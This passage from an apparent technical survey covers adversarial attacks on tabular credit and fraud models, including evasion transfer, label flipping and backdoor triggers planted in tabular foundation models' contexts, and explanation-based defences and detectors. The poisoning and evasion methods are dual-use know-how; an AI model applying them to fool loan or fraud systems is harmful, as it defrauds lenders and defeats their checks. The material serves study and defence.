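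However, it is hard to predict which models will make good surrogates. XGBoost is a poor surrogate for a random forest, although both consist of trees, and attacks designed for the other models hardly affect STG. On the phishing websites data, XGBoost still recognised 72.9% of phishing sites when the records had been altered to fool VIME, compared with 16.3% after a direct attack. The surrogates were also trained on the same public data as the targets. A fraudster would need comparable records, which banks rarely release.

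Most attackers lack full access to the target model, but researchers test whether attacks transfer between models far less often than they test direct attacks. Only 15 of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed measure transfer. In their tables, at least 24 of the 32 black-box attacks are query-based and only 7 are transfer-based. One of the query-based attacks uses SHAP values to choose its direction. All 19 gradient-based attacks assume white-box access.

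### Models that read labelled examples

The models discussed so far learn from a bank's records before they make predictions. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers have already trained on many tables, mostly synthetic ones. The bank gives it a set of labelled records, called the context, along with the new record, and the model returns a prediction without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known examples.

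*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) investigated how these models use the context. TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote over the labels of the context records, with most of the weight given to a handful that it treats as similar to the new record. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged the context records of each class and chose the class with the nearest average. These are approximations, but the weighted vote's output had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFNv2's probabilities across 49 datasets.

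Suppose a model gives 60% of the weight for a new applicant to a past loan that ended in default, and the other 40% to two repaid loans, so it predicts default. The applicant can change her own record so that the repaid loans get more than half the weight, which is evasion. Someone with access to the bank's database could instead relabel the defaulted loan as repaid, which is a form of poisoning that takes effect without retraining.

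Djilani and colleagues tested evasion with full access to the model's weights and context. The next table shows the share of positive cases each model recognised before and after a direct CAA attack.

| Model | Lending Club | Phishing websites | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
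| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models are about as easy to fool as XGBoost, and much easier than STG. Doubling the permitted size of the change barely affected the results on Lending Club or the phishing data. On the phishing data, however, extending the evolutionary search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved the share of sites that the models still recognised.

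Keeping such a model's context secret does little to protect a bank if the attacker can train a good surrogate of another kind. On Lending Club, secrecy did help against an attacker who used TabPFNv2 itself as the surrogate. The target recognised 9.2% of bad loans when the attacker had the bank's exact context, 32.6% with other records from the same source, and 46.0% with a tenth of the bank's context. But when the surrogate was VIME, which doesn't use the context, the target recognised only 9.9%.

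### Defending a model through its context

Adversarial training normally changes a model's weights. For foundation models, Djilani and colleagues propose changing the context instead, in a method they call adversarial in-context learning:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and use the other four as the context.
3. Attack records in the part set aside, always starting from their original values, and keep their true labels.
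4. Put the altered records back into the context in place of the originals.
5. Do the same for the other parts, then divide the context again and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

The context then contains examples of bad loans disguised as good ones, with their true labels. An applicant who disguises her record in a similar way is likely to resemble them. The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning for TabPFNv2, using the share of positive cases recognised after a CAA attack.

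| Defence | Lending Club | Phishing websites | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| New weights, using CAA | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| New context, using CAPGD | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
| New context, using CAA | **41.2%** | **69.4%** | **51.5%** |

The new context had little effect on predictions for unaltered records. On Lending Club, the share of bad loans recognised without an attack rose slightly, from 59.7% to 60.4%. But the defence depends heavily on the attack used to build it. Building it with CAPGD, which needs less computation, gave little protection against CAA on Lending Club and almost none on the phishing data. Even the best version performed well below the strongest adversarially trained specialised network, which recognised 69.9% of bad Lending Club loans under attack.

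### Tampering with the context

The examples in a model's context can be used to attack it as well as to protect it. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the context records that were closest, on average, to all the others. This lowered the accuracy of TabPFNv2 by 3.7 percentage points and that of TabICLv2 by 3.3, averaged over 24 datasets. Both lost more accuracy than an ordinary neural network trained on the same corrupted records, as expected of models that rely directly on similar examples.

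Nassiri and colleagues compared three ways to tamper with a context of 2,000 records, using two datasets of ordinary and malicious network traffic. The results below are for the CIC-IDS2017 dataset.

- **False labels.** The attacker marks malicious records as harmless. With 20% false labels, the accuracy of TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9%, while TabICL's fell to 88.2%.
- **A backdoor.** The attacker adds an unusual pattern, the trigger, to a few records and labels them harmless. Any malicious record with the same trigger should then pass. Ten such records were enough to get 95.9% of them past TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% past TabICL, with almost no effect on ordinary predictions.
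- **Selection.** The attacker chooses which genuine, correctly labelled records enter the context, and favours those close to the opposite class. This had no systematic effect, even when they made up 20% of the context.

The backdoor is the most worrying result because a bank that checks only overall accuracy would not notice it. But a simple range check would catch the fixed trigger, which sets the chosen features to ten standard deviations above the average. The backdoor never worked on XGBoost, but only because the researchers trained that model on clean records as a control, so the experiment doesn't show that XGBoost is safer. Earlier research they cite planted strong backdoors in XGBoost through its training data.

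Their test of evasion has similar limits. The attack could change every feature and did not have to keep the columns consistent with each other, so some of the altered records may not correspond to any possible network traffic. Part of its success also came from the models' general fragility. At the largest permitted change on CIC-IDS2017, the attack fooled TabICL only 0.6 percentage points more often than random noise did. The models were also almost perfect on unaltered records from both datasets, whereas on loan default even XGBoost misses about a third of the bad loans without an attack.

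## Why are explanations and adversarial examples related?

Explaining a decision and attacking it both require knowing how the model's output changes when the record changes. With this knowledge, an explainer can tell a rejected applicant which entries counted against her, and an attacker can choose which entries to falsify. When the score is linear, both calculations start from the same weights but can still rank the features differently.

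### Three quantities from the same weights

The invented loan model from the first example has the weights w = (2, −2, 1) for income, debts and years at the address. The rejected applicant's record is x = (−0.5, 0.3, −0.2), and her score f(x) is −1.8.

- **The gradient.** Because the score is linear, this is simply w.
- **The closest point on the boundary.** A change r alters the score by w·r. Among all changes of the same length, the one that points along w alters it most, so the shortest successful change has the form r = t × w. It reaches zero when f(x) + t‖w‖² = 0, which gives r = −f(x)w ÷ ‖w‖². This is the DeepFool solution.
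- **The SHAP value.** Before feature j is known, its expected contribution to the score is w_j times its average. Afterwards, the contribution is w_j × x_j. If the features are independent, learning one says nothing about the others, so the difference is the same in whatever order the features become known. The SHAP value is therefore w_j × (x_j − average of feature j).

The table adds a second applicant, who earns €30,000, owes exactly the average of €10,000 and has lived at her address for 2 years. Her score is also −1.8.

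| | Income | Debts | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Shortest change to the boundary | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| SHAP values, first applicant | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| SHAP values, second applicant | −1.0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The second applicant's debts have a SHAP value of zero. But understating them by €2,000 would raise her score by 0.8 points, as much as adding €4,000 to her income. An attacker who relied on the SHAP values would ignore the debts and falsify her years at the address, even though changing that feature by the same number of standard deviations gains only half as much. SHAP values are an imperfect guide to a model's weak points because they measure how far each feature has already moved the score from the average, not how far it could still move it.

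A nonlinear model's gradient differs from record to record. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that explainers and attackers of such models both treat the model as linear near the record. Large entries in the gradient mark the features that matter most to the current output, and a step against the gradient lowers that output fastest. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss instead, but for the usual logarithmic loss this is the gradient of the predicted probability with its sign reversed and its length rescaled.

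Refinements of explanation methods also have counterparts in attacks. Because a single gradient can be noisy, the explanation method SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many nearby points, and some attacks take a random step before they compute the gradient. Integrated gradients, another explanation method, averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference record to the record being explained, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's difference from the reference. Iterative attacks such as PGD also use gradients from a series of points. For a linear model with the average applicant as the reference, integrated gradients gives w_j × (x_j − average of feature j), which equals the SHAP value.

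Explanations and attacks that rely on gradients also fail on the same models. In the earlier model with three voting trees, the gradient is zero everywhere around the record, so a gradient explanation would be as useless as FGSM. SHAP still works because it compares the model's outputs for quite different values of a feature, much as the successful attacks on trees do.

### An explanation built from attacks

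An attack can even serve as a tool for explanation. If a record is far from the decision boundary, nearly all of LIME's random samples get the same label, and its linear model may reveal little about where the boundary is. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, use attacks to find it:

1. Create nearby records by adding a limited amount of random noise to the original.
2. Attack each of them until its label changes.
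3. Attack the result until the label changes back. This gives two records close to the boundary, one on each side.
4. Fit a logistic regression to all these pairs and use its coefficients as the explanation.

If the classifier is itself linear, the coefficients should point roughly along w, the direction in which DeepFool moves a record.

The researchers tested ABLE on six tabular datasets, including Adult and one on credit default, with three types of neural network for each. They measured fidelity, which is how well the simple model reproduces the network's behaviour near the record, and stability, which is how little the explanation changes when the record changes slightly. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network, and the highest stability in 12. The researchers tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, which may have given it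 more chances to come first than LIME and its other rivals. Even so, the results show that attacks can locate a boundary well enough to improve explanations of decisions on tabular data.

### Counterfactuals from the same optimisation problem

The connection is closest for counterfactual explanations, because they also look for a small change that alters the decision. Wachter and colleagues search for the record x′ that minimises

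(f(x′) − s)² + λ × distance(x, x′),

where s is the score the applicant wants. The C&W attack minimises

c × ℓ(x′) + distance(x, x′),

where the loss ℓ falls to zero once the label flips. Both sums reward success and penalise distance, as LowProFool's does.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the solutions coincide for a linear score. With the squared l2 norm as the distance, the counterfactual change is

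r = (s − f(x)) × w ÷ (‖w‖² + λ).

C&W and DeepFool also move the record along w, so the three methods can differ only in how far they go.

According to the paper, the counterfactual matches DeepFool's solution if s = 0 and λ = ‖w‖² ÷ (‖w‖² − 1). This formula is wrong because the derivation drops a factor of 1/λ. In the loan model, ‖w‖² is 9, so the formula gives λ = 1.125. The resulting change, (0.36, −0.36, 0.18), raises the applicant's score only to −0.2, so the model still rejects her. With s = 0, the two solutions coincide only in the limit as λ approaches zero. For larger values of λ, raising the target s can make them match. For example, λ = 1 and s = 0.2 give exactly DeepFool's change.

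C&W doesn't have this problem because its loss falls at a constant rate until the label flips. In the loan model, any c of at least 0.2 brings the record to the boundary. The error therefore affects the recommended setting but not the paper's main conclusion, that the methods find essentially the same change.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactual explanations, with a method that produces "natural adversarial examples". Both search the latent space of a generative model, as the attack by He and colleagues does, and look for the smallest latent change that reverses the decision. If they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed, the two optimisation problems are identical. The paper also gives an upper limit for the distance between their results, but this is the sum of how far each result can be from the original record, so it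 would hold even if the two methods moved the record in opposite directions.

The researchers used logistic regression and neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They ranked the features by how an attack changes them and by how a counterfactual method changes them, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlations for the neural networks on two of the datasets.

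| Attack | Adult: Wachter's method | Adult: C-CHVAE | COMPAS: Wachter's method | COMPAS: C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | **0.93** | 0.63 | **0.97** | 0.65 |
| Natural adversarial examples | 0.74 | **0.98** | 0.71 | **1.00** |

The agreement is strongest between methods that search in the same way, either by gradient or in the latent space. However, the set-up removed several reasons why the results might differ in practice. All the methods used the l2 norm and could change every feature, including age, and both latent-space methods used the same autoencoder. A useful explanation for an applicant would change only a few entries and not her age. The correlations also don't measure the size of a change, so two changes in the same direction count as identical even if one is ten times as large.

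### Whether the new decision is deserved

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also consider the two formally equivalent. In their view, the difference is in what the features mean to people, who can understand a higher income as an explanation but not a slightly brighter pixel.

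Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and gives the example of a classifier that is always right. Such a classifier has counterfactuals, because for any record there is a closest one with a different label. But it has no adversarial examples, since nothing can fool it. The two concepts therefore can't be the same, and he defines them differently:

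- A counterfactual is the closest record that gets a different label.
- An adversarial example is any record within a chosen distance that gets a different label and that the model misclassifies.

The permitted distance differs because an attacker may prefer a record well past the decision boundary, which other models are more likely to misclassify too. An explanation needs the closest record because a more distant one may include changes that made no difference to the decision. If the alternative record also changed a loan applicant's sex from female to male, she might wrongly think she was refused the loan because of her sex. Freiesleben considers misclassification a more important difference than distance.

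He leaves purpose out of the definitions because someone who wants to deceive a bank may ask for a counterfactual to find out how, and an engineer may generate adversarial examples to improve a model. He also doesn't accept that the meaning of the features distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples. If it did, researchers could attack tabular models with counterfactual methods, but Ballet and colleagues designed a new attack.

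In his loan example, the explanation is that an applicant would have got the loan with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. The attack is to claim two more pets than she has. The model then accepts her, which is a mistake because the pets do not make her a better risk.

The definition works less well if she lies about her salary instead. The model then receives the same numbers it would from someone who really earns that much and deserves the loan. Freiesleben assigns the true label to the record, so the false salary might not count as an adversarial example. This problem disappears if the true label belongs to the applicant rather than to the numbers she submits.

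Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker can tell an attack from a counterfactual explanation. If an applicant falsely reports a higher salary, the bank cannot detect the lie from the numbers alone and has to check whether they are true. Actually earning that salary takes longer, and Freiesleben notes that the applicant may be five years older by the time she does, when the bank may reject her because of her age or use a different model.

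### Counterfactuals that the data do not support

A counterfactual can also be a poor explanation because the training data contains no similar records. Freiesleben credits Laugel and colleagues (2019) with pointing out that common distance measures, such as the l1 norm, can produce such unjustified counterfactuals.

In Lending Club, a formula ties the instalment to the loan amount. A search that treats each column separately might lower the loan from $10,000 to $9,000 without changing the instalment. No training record has this combination, so the model's prediction for it is unreliable. If the applicant then applies for $9,000, the lender's software calculates a lower instalment, and the model receives a different record from the one in the explanation.

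Freiesleben argues that this problem is worse for images. Image classifiers have so many inputs that their training data cover only a tiny part of the possible pictures, so a small change can easily move a picture outside that part. Tabular data have fewer inputs with simpler relations between them, and explanation methods often change only a few. But the search must be constrained to preserve these relations, as the unconstrained attacks on Lending Club showed.

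### A duality between reasons and changes

The results so far compare particular methods. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a more general relationship that holds for any classifier that gives each record exactly one label. It applies to explanations in a strict logical sense, not to attributions such as SHAP values:

- An explanation of a decision is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees this decision. Every record that contains these values gets it, and none of the values can be left out.
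- A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different decision.

Suppose a bank accepts applicants who have both a steady job and enough savings, or who have a guarantor. The decision depends on three yes-or-no features and can be written as (job and savings) or guarantor. The sets for the decision "reject" are as follows.

| Explanations of a rejection | Counterexamples |
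|---|---|
| No job, no guarantor | Job, savings |
| No savings, no guarantor | Guarantor |

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample in at least one feature. For instance, the explanation "no job, no guarantor" contradicts the counterexample "job, savings" on the job and the counterexample "guarantor" on the guarantor. If an explanation and a counterexample did not contradict each other, a record could match both, and the bank would have to both reject and accept it.

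This lets us compute one column from the other. We find the counterexamples by reversing one value from each explanation. Reversing "no guarantor", which appears in both, gives "guarantor". Reversing "no job" and "no savings" gives "job, savings". The remaining choices, such as "job, guarantor", are not minimal because the guarantor alone is enough.

Changing an applicant's record to match the closest counterexample, while leaving her other entries as they are, produces an adversarial example. If she has a job but neither savings nor a guarantor, she can falsely claim either one, which changes a single entry. Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the closest record with a different prediction, which Freiesleben would call a counterfactual, so their theorem applies equally to an applicant who really finds a guarantor.

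The sets in the table hold for all applicants. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a separate, later duality that applies to a single record. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) illustrate it in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* with a rule of the same form as the bank's. For the applicant with a job, the only minimal explanation of her rejection consists of savings and guarantor. The minimal sets of features she could change to reverse the rejection are savings alone and guarantor alone. A minimal explanation always contains at least one feature from each of these sets, and no more features than this requires. Likewise, each of these sets contains at least one feature from every minimal explanation, and no more than this requires.

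These sets are also directly connected to the l0 norm. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that if changing some set of k features can reverse the decision, an adversarial example exists that changes at most k features, and that each adversarial example provides such a set. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) extends the duality to changes within a fixed distance. An explanation is then a minimal sufficient reason why no adversarial example exists within that distance.

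A bank could use such an explanation as a list of entries to verify. Once it has confirmed that the applicant has neither savings nor a guarantor, nothing she writes about her job can get her the loan. Likewise, in the three-tree example, official records of income and age were enough to rule out an attack.

SHAP values do not provide such a list. Suppose that half of all applicants have a job, half have savings and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. The rejected applicant's SHAP values are then +0.08 for the job, −0.29 for the savings and −0.42 for the guarantor. The job gets a nonzero score although changing it alone would not change the decision. The guarantor gets a larger negative score than the savings although either one alone would be enough to reverse the decision.

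The logical approach needs a complete description of the model, and the 2019 theorem assumes that numerical features have been divided into ranges. Its sets also don't show how much effort each change would take. But the 2026 paper reports that such calculations are practical for XGBoost and neural networks. It introduces counterfactual explanations that hold for a whole group of records. The rejected applicant would learn that the bank will accept her if she has a guarantor, whatever else changes, but that savings will be enough only as long as she keeps her job. These explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular counterfactual methods, which guarantee the new decision for only one exact record.

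### Are robust models easier to interpret?

If explanations and attacks depend on the same gradients, training that makes a model harder to attack might also make it easier to explain. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, say several studies have found this, but the argument depends on what "interpretable" means.

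Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) added a penalty for large input gradients to the training loss. The smaller the gradient at a record, the less a small change to that record can raise the loss. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the aim was to improve both robustness to transferred adversarial examples and the quality of gradient-based explanations.

Etmann and colleagues (2019) proposed a geometric reason, which is that an input aligns more closely with its saliency map the further it is from the decision boundary. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence the output. In a robust image classifier, the map may then look like the object in the photograph, so a person can see what the model responded to.

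For a linear score w·x with no constant term, the distance from a record x to the decision boundary is |w·x| ÷ ‖w‖. This equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and w, which is the gradient of the score. So among records of the same length, those further from the boundary align better with the gradient.

But alignment means little for a loan application. The cosine between the first applicant's record and the weights is −0.97, so they are almost perfectly aligned, but in opposite directions. This only shows that all three of her entries count against her and that their sizes are roughly proportional to the weights. It doesn't make the weights easier to read, because a list of three numbers doesn't look like an applicant. Alignment also depends on where each column's zero is set, which is arbitrary for a table in standard deviations.

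A better criterion for tables is the number of features an explanation needs. Ignatiev and colleagues cite work by Chalasani and colleagues, who used adversarial training to obtain logistic models that concentrate on fewer features. The linear case shows why this can work. If an attacker may change each feature by up to ε, the largest possible effect on the score is ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|), or 5ε in the loan model. Adversarial training therefore penalises every unit of weight, and a feature that adds little to the accuracy may end up with a weight of zero. This shortens the explanation and leaves an attacker fewer entries to exploit. The result depends on the norm. Under an l2 limit, the largest effect is ε‖w‖, and training is less likely to reduce small weights to exactly zero.

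Stability is another sensible criterion for tables. Vadillo and colleagues cite research that attributes unstable explanations, which change drastically between similar inputs, to irregular decision boundaries. If robust training smooths the boundary, two similar applicants should get similar explanations. This argument applies to neural networks on tables as well as on images, but not directly to tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient to penalise.

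For tables, the claim rests mainly on these arguments and the work on logistic models, while the best-known explanation, alignment, suits images. The recent results for ABLE do not settle the question, because they compare explanation methods, not ordinary models with robust ones. Researchers could test the claim directly by training the same network on Adult or credit data with and without adversarial training, then comparing the explanations on ABLE's two measures, fidelity and stability.

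## Can explanations help a reviewer catch a manipulated record?

A lie can change a decision only if it is in an entry that affects the model's output. A bank could therefore identify those entries in each application and ask for proof of them. It could also compute attributions for every application and flag any that look unusual. Researchers have tried both, but most of the evidence comes from tests of algorithms, not from loan officers at work.

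### A list of entries to verify

Renard and colleagues designed Local Adversarial Detection (LAD) for a company that sells credit insurance through an online form. The company can't check the model's decision right away, because it only finds out later whether the customer defaults, but it can check what the customer wrote. LAD treats every application as potentially false and returns the entries that matter most to the decision. If income is the only one, the company only needs to ask for proof of income.

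The method needs only the model's decisions, not its weights:

1. Draw random records that get the opposite decision. These are the support points.
2. Connect the application to each support point with a straight line, place further points along the line and let the model label them.
3. On each line, find the split that best separates accepted from rejected points. This is where the line crosses the decision boundary.
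4. Generate random records around each of these boundary points and label them too.
5. Train a small decision tree on these records, as a surrogate for the model near the boundary.
6. List the features by their importance in the tree.

Suppose a linear model gives an accepted application a score of +0.1 and a support point a score of −1.9. The score falls steadily along the line between them, so the label changes 5% of the way along.

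Renard and colleagues tried this on German Credit with a random forest of 200 trees. They used 1,000 support points per application and 100 points on each line, so each application takes at least 100,000 queries. A bank can run that many queries on its own model, but an outside attacker could not. Very close to the application, the surrogate agreed with the forest more often than one trained to imitate the whole model did, but this advantage disappeared at larger distances.

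They then illustrated the method with a single manipulated application. Changing the applicant's age from 47 to 46 was enough to make the forest accept it. LAD returned this list:

| Entry | Importance |
|---|---|
| Credit amount | 0.43 |
| Credit history | 0.28 |
| **Age** | **0.10** |
| Housing | 0.09 |
| Foreign worker | 0.07 |

Age is third on the list, but Renard and colleagues consider it the first entry that a customer could easily manipulate. Without the list, a reviewer would have no reason to doubt an age of 46, but seeing age on it could lead them to check the applicant's passport, which would show the real age.

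The example shows how the list could work, but Renard and colleagues did not measure how often the false entry in a manipulated application makes the list. They also left tests with real attack algorithms to later work. Age scores only 0.10, which is odd because a change of one year reverses the decision. This may be because the tree learns from the boundary points on all 1,000 lines, including those far from the application. A feature's importance then reflects a large stretch of the boundary, not just the part the applicant crossed.

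### When a short list misses the lie

LowProFool hides its changes in entries that the model uses but reviewers neglect. LAD does not depend on the reviewer's habits, so it could draw attention to those entries. This would help only if the list places them high enough for the reviewer to reach them.

The earlier applicant barely changed her income but claimed 4.5 extra years at her address. The model's weights were 0.8 for income and 0.4 each for savings and years at the address, so a list of features ordered by weight starts with income. If the reviewer verifies only income, her best attack is to report her true income, add €294 to her savings and claim 4.7 extra years. This raises the attack's perceptibility from 0.095 to just 0.097. Verifying her years at the address instead would have raised it to 0.30.

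The most useful entry to verify is therefore the one with the largest weight relative to the attention reviewers already give it. LAD measures only each entry's importance to the model. To order the list better, the bank would also need to know what its reviewers normally check.

A short list also works poorly if the attacker makes many small changes. For example, if a model has 20 entries, each with a weight of 0.2, an applicant who needs 0.4 more points can change every entry by 0.1 standard deviations. If she knows which five entries the bank will verify, she can leave those alone and change each of the other 15 by about 0.13.

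SHAP values would give a reviewer a worse list than LAD's boundary points. If an applicant falsely reports exactly the average income, that income has a SHAP value of zero in a linear model, so it falls to the bottom of the list no matter how sensitive the decision is to income.

### Alarms for unusual attributions

A reviewer can also compare a record's attributions with those of genuine records that received the same decision. If a manipulated record got its decision for unusual reasons, its attributions may look different.

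The idea comes from work on images. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, suspected that attacks mainly change fragile patterns that help a classifier but mean little to people. The classifier's decision on an attacked image would then rest more heavily on such patterns. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, separately for each class, and called the resulting set of numbers the image's signature. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 64 neurons gave 640 numbers per image. They trained a second neural network to tell the signatures of normal and attacked images apart.

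They measured the detector's ROC AUC, the probability that it scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one. It was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. When they left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the detector on it, the ROC AUC hardly changed (0.965 and 0.973). *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that simple classifiers recognised attacks from SHAP values with about 99% accuracy on 10,000 pairs of larger photographs.

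This may not carry over to tables. In a linear model with independent features, an unusual SHAP value means an unusual entry. In the first loan model, income contributes more than +3.0 points exactly when it is above €50,000, so an alarm for unusual contributions would flag the same applications as an alarm for unusual incomes. Attributions can add information only if the model combines features. For example, if it counts savings only for people with a job, the same savings can have different SHAP values for two applicants.

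### Detection rates on tables

Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, tested such an alarm on four types of tree ensemble. Their method has three steps:

1. For each class and feature, record the lowest and highest SHAP value among the genuine training records of that class.
2. When a new record arrives, note the class that the model predicts and compute the record's SHAP values.
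3. Raise an alarm if at least one value is outside the range for the predicted class.

Each class has its own ranges because a manipulated record may still look typical of its true class. A rejected applicant with a few altered entries resembles other rejected applicants but may look unusual among accepted ones.

The three datasets concern hateful Twitter users, deaths in intensive care and the resolution of video streams. None is about credit or fraud. Two attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, queried the target model directly. Five others used a neural network as a surrogate. One of these changed randomly chosen features, and the other four changed features that were important to a tree model. The table shows the share of successful attacks that set off the alarm, with a range for the last four.

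| Dataset | Model | Boundary | HopSkipJump | Surrogate, random features | Surrogate, important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Gradient boosting | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.6–100% |
| | LightGBM | 58.2% | 78.0% | 64.3% | 40.5–79.7% |
| | XGBoost | 26.4% | 67.6% | 86.4% | 22.0–92.1% |
| | Random forest | 63.2% | 30.8% | 100% | 50.0–100% |
| Intensive care | Gradient boosting | 29.0% | 19.4% | 7.3% | 1.8–10.8% |
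| | LightGBM | 4.1% | 3.9% | 22.3% | 2.4–17.5% |
| | XGBoost | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 3.3–6.4% |
| | Random forest | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0–0.7% |
| Video | Gradient boosting | 5.3% | 9.4% | 0.4% | 1.0–90.3% |
| | LightGBM | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 0.6–3.4% |
| | XGBoost | 38.9% | 25.2% | 0.4% | 1.0–31.5% |
| | Random forest | 66.6% | 87.6% | 0% | 0–79.0% |

Detection rates range from 0% to 100%, and no model or attack gives consistently high rates. On the intensive-care data, the alarm missed at least 70% of the successful attacks in every case. Some of the high rates come from very few records. On the Twitter data, the attack with random features fooled the random forest for only 2.7% of 182 users, so the 100% detection rate is based on five successful attacks.

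The alarm caught some attacks that other detectors missed. Itzhakev and colleagues compared it with two detectors that use only the entries: an isolation forest, which flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and an autoencoder, which flags records it reconstructs poorly. In one attack on gradient boosting with the video data, both detectors missed almost all the altered records, while 90.3% of those records had unusual SHAP values. But in the Boundary attack on XGBoost with the Twitter data, the isolation forest caught all of the altered records, and only 26.4% had unusual SHAP values. These results support the researchers' advice to monitor both entries and attributions, although a second detector also adds false alarms.

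Itzhakev and colleagues report false-alarm rates between 0.07% and 4.99% for the isolation forest and the autoencoder, but don't report one for the SHAP alarm. The training records can't set off the SHAP alarm because they define its ranges, but new genuine records sometimes will. If a range comes from n records and a new value is equally likely to take any rank among them, the new value falls outside the range with probability 2 ÷ (n + 1).

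Suppose half of the 3,320 training records in the Twitter experiment are ordinary users. A new ordinary user then has a 2 ÷ 1,661, or 0.12%, chance of falling outside the training range on each feature. Over 115 features, this could cause false alarms for as many as 14% of new ordinary users. The true rate is probably lower, because values of related features tend to fall outside their ranges together and the model may hardly use some features. But without a measured false-alarm rate, nobody can tell whether a detection rate of 60% or 90% is good.

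It is also uncertain how much class-specific ranges help. Itzhakev and colleagues found that they detected more attacks than a single range for all classes in most comparisons, often more than twice as many. But in 9 of the 84 comparisons, the single range detected more. This should be impossible, because the single range contains the range for each class, so any value outside it is also outside the class-specific range. The two sets of figures therefore can't come from the same records and SHAP values.

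### How far attributions move under attack

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how attributions change as an attack gets larger. They used one dataset of phishing websites and three of network traffic. For each feature, they took the average absolute difference between its SHAP values before and after the attack, then averaged the results over all features. This gives the drift D(ε), where ε is the largest permitted change to any feature. Their Explainability Stability Index (ESI) summarises how the drift grows until ε reaches its maximum of 0.3 standard deviations:

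ESI = 1 − the average of D(ε) ÷ D(0.3) over all ε from 0 to 0.3.

If the drift grows in a straight line, this average is one half and the ESI is 0.5. If the drift is already close to its maximum at a tiny ε, the ESI is close to 0. In the first loan model, an attack that changes every feature by ε changes the three SHAP values by 2ε, 2ε and ε, so the ESI is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if all the weights were a hundred times larger because, as Rajhans and Khawarev point out, the index describes the shape of the drift curve, not the size of the drift.

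The table shows the results for ZOO and Square Attack.

| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square | XGBoost, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

All the values are below 0.3, so much of the drift appears as soon as the attack makes small changes. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that XGBoost's explanations are less stable than a random forest's, but the evidence is mixed. In five repeated runs, the forest had the higher index every time on UNSW-NB15, but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost had the higher index. They attribute this reversal to the formula, because XGBoost's average drift there was about ten times the forest's but grew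 more gradually. However, they also caution that SHAP values are in log-odds for XGBoost and probabilities for the forest, so comparing the size of the drift isn't reliable either.

A more robust finding is that attributions can change even when the model's decision does not. On the phishing data, ZOO hardly reduced XGBoost's accuracy but still changed the SHAP values. An analyst who uses these values to investigate an alert could focus on the wrong features even though the model's label is correct.

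Drift alone doesn't make an attack detectable, because the bank never sees the original record. The first loan applicant's lies change her SHAP values from (−1.0, −0.6, −0.2) to (−0.2, +0.2, 0), an average drift of 0.6. But the bank sees only the second set, and an honest, average applicant would also have values close to zero. Rajhans and Khawarev did not test a detector, and their attacks could break the rules between columns, so their results don't show how much drift a feasible attack would cause.

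### How many alarms are real

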